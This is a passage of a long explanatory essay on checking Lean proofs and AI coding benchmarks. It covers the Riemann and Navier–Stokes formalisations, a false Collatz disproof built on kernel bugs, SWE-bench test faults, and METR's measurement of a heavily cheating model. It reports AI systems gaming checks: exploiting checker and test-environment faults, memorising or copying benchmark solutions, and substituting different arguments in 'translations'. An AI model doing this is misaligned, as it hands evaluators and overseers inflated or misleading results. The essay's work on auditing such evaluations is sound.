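In words, if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function has to return a value for every input, as with subtraction of natural numbers. Excluding 1 stops that arbitrary value from affecting the theorem.

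There are good reasons to trust this statement. Loeffler and Stoll published it long before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof. The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem, a result about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. That proof would probably have failed if the underlying definitions had been wrong.

A theorem in Alpöge's files could still look like Mathlib's statement but mean something else, because Lean lets a library introduce its own notation, and one line among 17 million could change what a symbol stands for. A useful comparison therefore has to cover the definitions behind the statement as well as its wording. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's.

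The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes one tool for this job called comparator. Someone first writes the theorem statement in a separate file that they trust. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the computer. It then exports the proof and checks outside the sandbox that the exported theorem statement matches the one in the trusted file.

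The export is necessary because tactics in a Lean file can run any code while Lean builds the file, including code that tampers with the checker. An export contains only the finished definitions, statements and proofs, with nothing to run. The manual puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as malicious ones, because a model might exploit a weakness even if the person using it is honest.

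The manual sets out four levels of checking:

| Check | What it adds | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | Catches unfinished proofs and faulty tactics | The statement, and the honesty of every imported library |
| List of axioms | Catches gaps and extra axioms anywhere the proof relies on them | The same, except for the axioms |
| lean4checker, which sends stored proofs through the kernel again | Catches theorems that code added without the kernel's approval | That no code attacked the computer or changed how Lean reads the statement |
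| Comparator with external checkers | Guards against malicious proofs and bugs in a single checker | The trusted file, the sandbox, comparator, Lean's logic, and that the checkers don't all share a bug |

The list of axioms also shows where a proof uses native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result without the kernel repeating the calculation. Since version 4.29, Lean's built-in tactics record each such calculation as a separate axiom. A proof that uses one of these axioms also relies on the compiler, and external checkers can't confirm the proof.

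### Checkers with their own proofs of correctness

The Riemann proof went through Lean's official kernel and several other checkers, including some written in different programming languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. According to Mint, the organisations offered this in response to worries about flaws in Lean's logic.

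A guarantee like that needs assumptions. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. If a checker accepted every valid Lean proof, and Lean could prove that the checker never accepts a proof of a contradiction, Lean would have proved itself consistent. A Lean proof that the checker is sound must therefore cover only part of Lean's logic or assume something that Lean can't prove.

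Another option is to prove only that the checker follows Lean's rules, which leaves open whether those rules are sound. Mathematicians have good reason to think they are. They have shown that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when certain very large infinite sets are added, and few doubt that it does.

The proof also has to apply to the program that runs. Con-leche is written in Lean, so its guarantee depends on the compiler or interpreter that runs it. For Con-ron, which is written in Rust, the proof has to describe the code accurately and the Rust compiler has to work correctly. Both programs also need to read the exported file correctly. If Lean checked the soundness proofs, a kernel bug could in principle have let a false one through, although an honest author would be very unlikely to trigger one by accident.

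These checkers still add useful evidence, because a mistake would have to get past both a program whose design has been proved correct and several ordinary checkers. I put more weight on the combination than on the claim that any one checker can't be wrong.

### What remains open about the Riemann proof

The certificate covers the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta, but that proof wasn't certified in the joint statement. As of December 2026, no journal had published a complete human-readable account. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, said he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it.

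The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hasn't decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the prize rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". International Business Times reports that the institute will make an award only once formal verification is complete. Bridson also called the announcement historically significant and expects the proof to take time to understand.

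### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that repeatedly changes a positive whole number, halving it if it's even, and multiplying it by three and adding one if it's odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved or disproved it.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and both the official kernel and a slightly outdated version of Nanoda, the main external checker, accepted it. The Lean developers later explained what had happened in an article that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

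The bug involved inductive types, which people define by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a tree can be a label with a list of smaller trees. To handle that list, the kernel makes a special copy of the list type for trees.

Some types take an argument that they never use. The kernel copied such a type without the unused argument, then checked the copy instead of the original. A definition could therefore include a meaningless argument, such as text where Lean requires a number, and the kernel would still approve it.

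Kumar's file used this gap to prove False, Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof. Every statement follows from False, so the same trick could have "proved" either the Collatz conjecture or its negation. The list of axioms doesn't reveal this kind of fault, because the kernel doesn't record the step it skipped as an assumption.

People writing ordinary Lean code would not have run into the bug, because the part of Lean that reads their code rejects the argument. Kumar's file bypassed that part by using metaprogramming, in which code builds a definition and sends it straight to the kernel. The developers describe the fault as an error in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic.

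Nanoda did check the unused argument, but it had an unrelated bug. When a proof extracted one component of a structured object, Nanoda didn't verify the name of the object's type. Kumar's file exploited both bugs by placing an expression that Nanoda wrongly accepted in the argument that the kernel skipped. Nanoda's developer had fixed the Nanoda bug a week before anyone reported the kernel bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

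Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about Nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs came to light at about the same time because AI models had become good enough to find them.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix ready within an hour, Breitner reviewed it, and new releases followed. Anyone who relies on two checkers needs current versions of both.

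### How independent are the checkers?

If two checkers each missed 1% of invalid proofs, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one invalid proof in 10,000 would get past both. This arithmetic doesn't apply when someone is looking for a proof that fools both. A person or a model can search for a bug in each checker and use both bugs in one proof, as in the Collatz file.

Checkers can also share bugs. Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its developers had copied the kernel's method for inductive types. The Lean Kernel Arena tests each checker on 97 invalid proofs it should reject, 150 valid ones it should accept, and 30 corner cases that have no required answer. In late November 2026, it listed 36 checkers, including variants of the same program, compared with the five that Breitner (2026) counted in February.

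| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs: rejected, accepted, declined | Valid proofs: accepted, rejected, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | 97, 0, 0 | 150, 0, 0 |
| Nanoda | Rust | 97, 0, 0 | 148, 0, 2 |
| con-leche | Lean | 94, 0, 3 | 144, 0, 6 |
| con-ron | Rust | 94, 0, 3 | 144, 0, 6 |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97, 0, 0 | 143, 7, 0 |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 84, 2, 11 | 116, 1, 33 |

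A checker declines a proof when it doesn't support a feature, runs out of time or crashes. Declining gives no verdict, so it can't mislead anyone. Accepting an invalid proof is much worse, and 27 of the 36 checkers never did.

The other nine accepted at least one invalid proof. Six of them, written in five different languages, accepted the same one. Checkers written in different languages can therefore share an error if their developers copy the same code or misunderstand the same rule. vow-lean-kernel, which was written entirely by an AI agent, accepted two invalid proofs, although its developer describes it as "sound-by-construction" in the Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*.

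A perfect score is reassuring, but a checker can pass every test and still have a bug that nobody has thought to test for. Many of the tests target specific mistakes that a checker might make. One of them, nested-unused-param, appears to reproduce the July fault, which the official kernel now catches.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the episode in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He points out that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and that someone might find another tomorrow. The title question is about how many rules a kernel should contain.

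Lean's kernel includes detailed rules for inductive types, which is where the July bug was. Isabelle/HOL, the most widely used version of Isabelle, handles inductive types in code outside the kernel. That code builds each new type from simpler definitions, and the kernel checks the steps, so a mistake in the code normally causes an error message instead of a false theorem.

Lean's larger kernel lets it calculate with these types directly, which makes many proofs shorter. But the design also makes independent checkers harder to write. They all have to implement the same complicated rules, and their developers are likely to make mistakes in the same difficult places.

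### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. Another of the Clay Institute's prize problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow under these equations always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that such a flow can break down in finite time, a breakdown mathematicians call blow-up. It published a paper in ordinary mathematical language and a Lean proof. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company had put its results fully into Lean.

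In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the Lean proof with the paper and found that the two use different arguments in several places, so the Lean proof does not necessarily confirm the paper's arguments.

One difference is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns the solution $\varphi$ of an equation that appears within the larger proof:

$$(\sqrt{2}-1)\,\frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial y_1} + \frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial y_2} = F.$$

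Here $F$ is a smooth function that repeats in both directions and has an average of zero. The lemma limits how large $\varphi$ and its derivatives can be, given the size of $F$ and its derivatives. Let $\lVert G\rVert_r$ be the largest absolute value reached by $G$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$. The two versions are

$$\text{paper: } \lVert\varphi\rVert_m \le C_m\lVert F\rVert_{m+4}, \qquad \text{Lean: } \lVert\varphi\rVert_m \le K_m\lVert F\rVert_{m+5}.$$

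To bound the solution itself ($m = 0$), the paper needs four derivatives of $F$ and the Lean proof needs five. The paper's claim is stronger because it assumes less about $F$.

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up an infinite series. Both write $F$ as a sum of waves, each with a pair of whole-number frequencies $k = (k_1, k_2)$. To solve the equation, they divide the size of each wave by a multiple of $(\sqrt{2}-1)k_1 + k_2$. This divisor can be close to zero, so the division can enlarge a wave by a factor of up to about $|k|$. Taking $m$ derivatives can multiply the wave's size by up to about $|k|^m$ more.

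If $F$ has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. Each term in the series is then at most a constant times

$$|k|^m \cdot |k| \cdot |k|^{-(m+4)} = |k|^{-3}.$$

The number of frequency pairs at distance about $r$ from zero grows in proportion to $r$. Together they contribute about $r \cdot r^{-3} = r^{-2}$, and the sum over $r$ is finite. With one derivative fewer, they would contribute about $r^{-1}$, and the sum would diverge. The Lean proof uses one more derivative than the paper, so its terms shrink like $|k|^{-4}$ and the series converges faster.

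Lean therefore never checked the paper's four-derivative bound, although the calculation above suggests that it's correct. The extra derivative doesn't invalidate the Lean proof, because $F$ is smooth and so has derivatives of every order. The difference between the two texts isn't evidence of a mistake in either.

Another difference is harder to assess. To show that two solutions are the same, the paper bounds a quantity that involves the difference in their pressures and the difference in their velocities, $w$, in a region whose size depends on $R$. The two bounds are

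$$\text{paper: } \frac{C}{R}\Big[\sqrt{B_R}\,(1+B_R) + \Big(\frac{B_R}{R}\Big)^{3/4}\Big],$$

$$\text{Lean: } \frac{C}{R}\Big[\Big(A_R+\frac{1}{R}\Big)\big(1+\sqrt{B_R}\big) + \Big(\frac{B_R}{R}\Big)^{3/4}\Big].$$

$B_R$ measures the size of $w$ in the region, and $A_R$ measures how sharply it varies. The two bounds have the same last term, but their first terms differ, and only Lean's contains $A_R$. The paper's proof cites a published theorem about the operators that link pressure to velocity, while the Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact and an extra derivative. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that Lean checked neither the paper's bound nor its argument.

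### Why the theorem can stand without the paper

A Lean proof doesn't depend on the written paper, so if the formal statement is right and the checkers work, the theorem is true even if the paper's argument is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues accept this. They say the Lean proof doesn't rule out errors in OpenAI's written argument, but they don't claim that the argument contains any.

They illustrate the problem with $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$, which is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a bad proof based on the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asked it to translate that argument into Lean. The factorisation is wrong, since at $x = 0$ it gives −1 instead of 1. The model found the correct one, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and wrote a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might think the original argument was sound.

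This happens because the usual test of success is whether Lean accepts the result. A model that gets stuck on a false or difficult step can look for another way to prove the theorem, and Lean will accept that proof too. This helps establish theorems, but it can leave errors in a paper's own proof undetected.

I think "mistranslation" is too strong for some of these cases. OpenAI described its files as formalisations of the "results" in its papers, which could mean the main theorems and not every step. People who formalise proofs by hand also change arguments to suit the available library. But anyone who wants to use the four-derivative bound in other work can't cite the Lean proof as support for it, and anyone who wants to learn the method has to check the paper in the usual way.

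GPT-6 Astra also identified both Navier–Stokes discrepancies, each in just over three minutes, when Bastounis and colleagues asked it to compare the texts. Checking its findings took careful work by hand. Publishers could run such comparisons routinely, although a model that finds no difference may have missed one.

Bastounis and colleagues also quote Lean users who examined Meta's machine-written library of 26 textbooks. Meta had checked the translations for accuracy, mainly with other AI models. It claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but one user couldn't find a statement there without a fatal error. Another reported that the system had proved exactly those parts of the algebraic geometry book that were already in Mathlib. These are individual comments, not a systematic audit, but they are a reason not to judge a library by its number of lines.

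By contrast, Alpöge's release included only a four-page note, so it had little written argument that could differ from the Lean proof, but it also gave mathematicians little to learn from.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues claim more generally that translating mathematics faithfully is harder than any computational problem. Their argument starts with a textbook that defines $n$ as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines $r = 1/(n+1)$ and states that $(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$.

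The algebra is trivial, but $n$ might not exist. For example, the equation $x_1 + x_2 - n = 0$ has a solution for every $n$, such as $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$, so there is no smallest $n$ for which it has none. A careless Lean translation can hide this, because Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. In that case $r$ is 1 and Lean accepts the theorem, even though the textbook's $r$ doesn't exist.

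They argue that a faithful translator should refuse to translate the passage when $n$ doesn't exist. No program can decide in every case whether $n$ exists, even using an imaginary machine that solves the halting problem (whether any given program will eventually stop). More complicated examples make the task harder still, without limit.

The mathematics behind this is standard, but the conclusion depends on what counts as a faithful translation. A translator could keep the textbook's assumption visible by writing "if there is a smallest such $n$, then …", without knowing whether $n$ exists. Under Bastounis and colleagues' definition, the translator must also find out whether the assumption is true, which is what makes the problem so hard.

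The result also concerns a program that must be right about every possible passage. It doesn't rule out one that translates a passage only when it can prove that everything in it exists, and otherwise flags it for help. Most textbooks prove that an object exists before they use it, so such a program could still handle much of ordinary mathematics. The general claim is less alarming than it seems, but the practical warning that Lean will accept a mistranslation as readily as a good translation is sound.

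### lean-zip: a correct program with security flaws

Lean can also check proofs about software. Lean-zip is a compression program with a machine-checked proof of correctness, yet it had two security problems. One was a denial-of-service flaw, which lets an attacker make a program crash or stop responding. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use for tasks such as reserving memory.

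The most natural thing to prove about a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original:

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x)) = x \quad\text{for every file } x.$$

This covers every file that the program compresses, but not files from elsewhere, which an attacker can construct by hand. For example, the header of a tiny file can list a data size larger than any computer could hold. If a program tries to reserve that much memory before checking the size, it can crash without contradicting the theorem.

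Nobody had proved anything about lean-zip that ruled out its denial-of-service flaw. A stronger specification could require the program to return either data or an error message for every possible input. Even that wouldn't be enough on its own, because Lean's logic treats a program as a mathematical function, which can use a list of any length and never runs out of memory or time. To rule out crashes of this kind, someone would have to describe the program's memory use and prove a limit on it.

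A better specification for lean-zip wouldn't have removed the runtime error. The proof concerns the function that the Lean code describes. The compiler turns that code into instructions that call the runtime, much of which is C and C++ code without a proof. A memory error there means the program can read or overwrite data it shouldn't, whatever has been proved about its output.

Other compiled Lean programs that use the same part of the runtime could have the same problem. These might include con-leche, whose proof of correctness is also about Lean code. This is a reason to compare con-leche's verdicts with those of checkers that don't need Lean's runtime.

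Ordinary testing can still find such faults. Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of damaged or random files, can reveal crashes in parts that the proof doesn't cover. It can't show that no faults remain, but proofs reduce the amount of code testers have to search.

### What to establish before relying on a verdict

1. **The exact statement.** Read the formal theorem and every definition it uses, or confirm that a tool has matched it to a statement you already trust. Look especially for default values, such as 0 for the smallest member of an empty set.

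2. **Who wrote the statement, and when.** A statement that experts published before the proof existed is safer than one that arrived with it.

3. **The axioms.** A normal Lean proof uses only the three standard ones. Anything else needs an explanation, including axioms that record the results of compiled code.

4. **How the checking was done.** For an AI-written proof, someone should build the files in a sandbox, export the result and check the export on a system that the original code couldn't reach.

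5. **Which checkers accepted it.** Find out their versions, whether they share code or methods, and whether any of them rejected or declined the proof. On the Arena, lean4lean rejected the test containing OpenAI's Navier–Stokes and Euler proofs, and the Arena's *Checker "kiota"* records that kiota declined it. The official kernel and many other checkers accepted it. The Arena counts lean4lean's verdict as a mistake, but a disagreement like this should always have an explanation.

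6. **What a "proved correct" checker assumes.** Ask whether the proof covers all of Lean's logic, what it takes for granted, and whether it applies to the program that people actually run.

7. **Whether the claim goes beyond the theorem.** A certificate for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't cover the generalised version, and a certificate for a theorem doesn't cover the argument in an accompanying paper.

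8. **For software, which inputs and resources the proof covers.** List the parts without a proof, including the compiler and runtime, and test them with hostile inputs before using the program on files from strangers.

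## SWE-bench: running tests to judge code

Few programs have a proof of correctness like lean-zip's. Programmers mostly rely on test suites instead, which are also the standard way to grade code written by AI models. SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark that uses them.

### From a repaired fault to a task

Suppose someone reports a fault in an open-source program on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. A developer repairs the fault and submits the change, usually with a few new tests. SWE-bench turns this history into a task. The model receives the code as it stood just before the repair, along with the text of the report, called the issue. It doesn't see the developer's repair or the tests. It writes its own change, called a patch, and a program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests:

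- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the developer's repair. They check that the fault is gone.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the repair. They check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

The patch succeeds only if every test in both groups passes.

The first version, from 2023, took its tasks from 12 Python projects. Many tasks were unfair because the issue was vague or the tests required details it didn't mention, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three per task, and kept 500. Scores on this subset, called SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

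The ground truth in each task is whether the patch fixes the problem the user reported. The tests are a convenient substitute, but developers wrote them to confirm one particular repair and had no reason to make them accept every good repair or reject every bad one.

### Wrong programs that pass

Here is a faulty sorting function in Python:

```
def sort_numbers(numbers):
    return sorted(set(numbers))
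```

The call to "set" removes duplicates. Given [3, 1, 2], the function returns [1, 2, 3] and passes. Given [2, 2, 1], it returns [1, 2] instead of [1, 2, 2] and fails. If the suite contains only the first test, the function passes, but this shows only that it works on [3, 1, 2].

Adding [9, 4, 7] and [5, 8, 6] wouldn't help, because neither list repeats a number. People who write tests by hand tend to pick tidy examples like these. Random inputs would do better. A list of three random digits contains a repeat 28% of the time, so ten such lists would have about a 96% chance of exposing the fault.

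*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in SWE-bench Verified. One task concerns how Django, a toolkit for building websites, passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the developer's fix converts it first. The original test uses only passwords that are already text, so it accepted 25 patches that left out the conversion and would fail if the password were a number.

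Other patches fix the visible symptom but miss effects elsewhere in the code. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a Django task about a function that makes text safe to display on a web page. The tests check the function's output but not the code that later turns web addresses in the text into links. A patch can therefore pass even if it leaves out a change that the link code needs.

Researchers find such patches by adding tests. In an early example, EvalPlus (2023) gave HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, about 80 times as many tests. Yu and colleagues recount that this showed the original tests weren't enough to establish that a program was correct. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. Of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks, 92 were wrong.

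*SWE-ABS* found many more by having a language model add tests. The model first writes tests for code that the repair affects but the existing tests never run. It then writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the tests so far, and adds tests to reject them. Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on patches from the 30 leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had originally passed, or 19.8%. The top submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and judged that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

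Generated tests can be too strict. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests required something specific to the developer's fix, and the researchers corrected them before calculating these results. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with a faulty added test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

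*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly about proofs for programs, used a harsher check. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 85.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A language model then searched for inputs on which the passing patches behaved differently from the developers' repairs. Only 58.2% of the tasks also passed this check. The paper says that 26.8% of the passing patches failed, but that figure is the drop in percentage points, and the share of passing patches that failed is about 32%. Some of those patches may be correct, since two good repairs can differ where the issue leaves a choice open, so the estimate of one in five from *SWE-ABS* is probably closer to the truth.

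### Correct programs that fail

One task in SWE-bench Verified asks for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The developer's repair added a helper function called "get_annotation", and the tests import it by that name, which the issue never mentions. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails at the import, before its code runs.

Tests can also require an output format that the issue doesn't specify. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives the example of a Django date field that crashed when someone entered a very large year. The only fix requested in the issue is to stop the crash, but the test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0". A patch that returned whatever the user had typed, as the field already does with other invalid dates, would fail.

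Some tests cover work the model was not asked to do. In one task from SymPy, the algebra library, the developer's change fixed three faults and came with tests for all three, but the task describes only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

Occasionally the expected result is wrong. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduces a harder successor to SWE-bench, which it presents as more varied and built from code that models haven't seen. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a check of 100 random SWE-bench Pro tasks, done with help from Claude. In one task, an operator means "is not one of". The number 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4, so the answer should be "true", but the test expects "false". The developer had made a mistake and fixed it later, but the benchmark uses the earlier tests,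 so only a patch with the same mistake can pass.

Xu and colleagues use a one-sided check, treating a failed public test as certain proof of an error. That is sensible for programming contests, where the problem normally specifies the output exactly, but in SWE-bench a failure may mean only that the model chose a different name from the one the test expects.

### OpenAI's two audits

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It chose those that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

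| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of one particular repair | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the task doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

OpenAI blames the tests for all of these in its summary, but in its detailed account it blames the tests, the description or both.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it selected because a model often failed them. Unfair tasks are especially common in such a group. If 59.4% of all 500 tasks had been nearly impossible, models could hardly have scored much above 41%, but the best had reached 80.9%. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the full set. The true number is probably higher, since the audit didn't cover the other 362.

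Aggarwal and Hu estimated how many tasks in the whole set have overly strict tests. They gave two language models each task's issue and tests, and flagged the task if both models predicted that some reasonable, correct patch would fail. This flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. On tasks that earlier evidence had shown to be sound or overly strict, the method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. But those were clear cases, and none of the sound ones came from SWE-bench Pro, so the 35% is less certain.

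They then checked the flags for SWE-bench Verified by running code. They had a language model loosen the tests in the flagged tasks and reran 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests. This time, 61% passed. Not all of these are correct, since loosening any test lets more patches through. When they made the model loosen tests in tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, mostly in five tasks.

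False acceptances and false rejections partly cancel in a model's score. In the *SWE-ABS* data, the average leading submission passed 368 of the 500 tasks, about 73 of them with wrong patches. Aggarwal and Hu estimate that a typical leading submission also had up to 45 correct patches rejected because the tests were too strict. If both figures are right, the corrected total would be about 340, and the score would fall only from 74% to 68% even though nearly a quarter of the verdicts were wrong. This is a rough calculation because the two studies used slightly different submissions and 45 is an upper bound.

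The second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, came out in July 2026 and covered SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

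This figure is a share of the whole public set, unlike the February one. It may still be too low, because nobody closely reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

A model can still pass a broken task. Leading models had already scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, more than the 66% to 73% of tasks that OpenAI considered sound, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Weak tests are one explanation. The engineers chose them as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. In the LessWrong audit, overly lenient tests were the most common problem. In one task, users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one.

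OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro in February when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. In July, it withdrew that recommendation.

### Problems seen in training

Models can also pass an unfair test if they have memorized the answer. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter, "edit_only", which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 added it, and its written reasoning included the idea that the parameter might have appeared around Django 4.1, which matches the release notes. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible.

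To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each reproduced exact details of at least some tasks or their fixes. Gemini did so when given only the task's identifier.

This kind of memory helps a model more when tests are strict. If one of two equally skilled models remembered the required names in half of the 82 faulty tasks, it would score about eight points higher than the other. The size of the real effect is unknown, because a model can sometimes guess a name from the surrounding code.

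Signs of memorisation were rarer in SWE-bench Pro, where no model produced a complete repair word for word. But Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' own records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### How cheating changes a measurement

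Copying a solution is a form of reward hacking because it passes the tests without doing the intended work. It can make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR, which evaluates AI models, found this in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored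 those attempts:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it never did. Leaving out attempts with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

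METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. Some of those results came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Hidden tests, better tests and code review

Developers can keep some tests hidden so that a model can't write its program to fit them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes on 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The models could see tests of each feature on its own. The hidden tests combined the features as real users would, according to the written specification. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another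 might group rows, while a hidden test would do both in a single query.

Nearly every system passed almost all the visible tests, but the hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests. When the researchers' own solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap in any run was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. But size alone accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in their analysis.

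Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that a program can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because of bugs rather than cheating. Either way, the gap shows how much the visible tests overstate the program's quality.

SWE-bench's tests have been hidden from the start, but hidden tests can still be too weak or too strict. *SWE-ABS* suggests that generated tests can catch many wrong patches, provided that someone also checks whether they reject correct ones. Loosening tests risks accepting wrong patches. Aggarwal and Hu kept a loosened test only if at least one test still failed on the old code and the developer's repair still passed. Even so, one of their loosened tests would accept a wrong file path such as "/tmp/pylint". *SWEPatchTest* (2026) addresses both risks by judging a test suite on several correct and several incorrect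 patches for the same issue.

A person who reviews the patch itself can accept a function with an unexpected name, or notice that a conversion is missing. The company Cognition applies this idea in FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 tasks made with more than 20 open-source maintainers. Each task took about 40 hours to make. A patch passes only if it meets every condition a maintainer would insist on before accepting it. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* claims a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, but the company is reporting on its own benchmark.

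Expert review doesn't guarantee sound tests. Three engineers had approved each task in SWE-bench Verified, but Aggarwal and Hu still flagged nearly a quarter of them.

No single benchmark has become the new standard. Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, Datacurve's set of 113 problems in five programming languages. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, experts vetted DeepSWE's problems, which come from private code so that models are less likely to have seen them. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks instead of adapting old code fixes.

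## What wrong verdicts do to training

Researchers disagree about how much wrong verdicts harm training. Some have found that a model learns almost as well when a fifth of the verdicts are wrong, while others have found that a checker with very few errors at the start can ruin a model. Whether the errors are random or follow a pattern the model can learn explains much of the disagreement.

### The reward gap between right and wrong answers

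Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, so $\rho^{+} = 0.1$ and $\rho^{-} = 0.2$. A wrong answer earns 0.1 on average and a right one earns 0.8. The gap between them is

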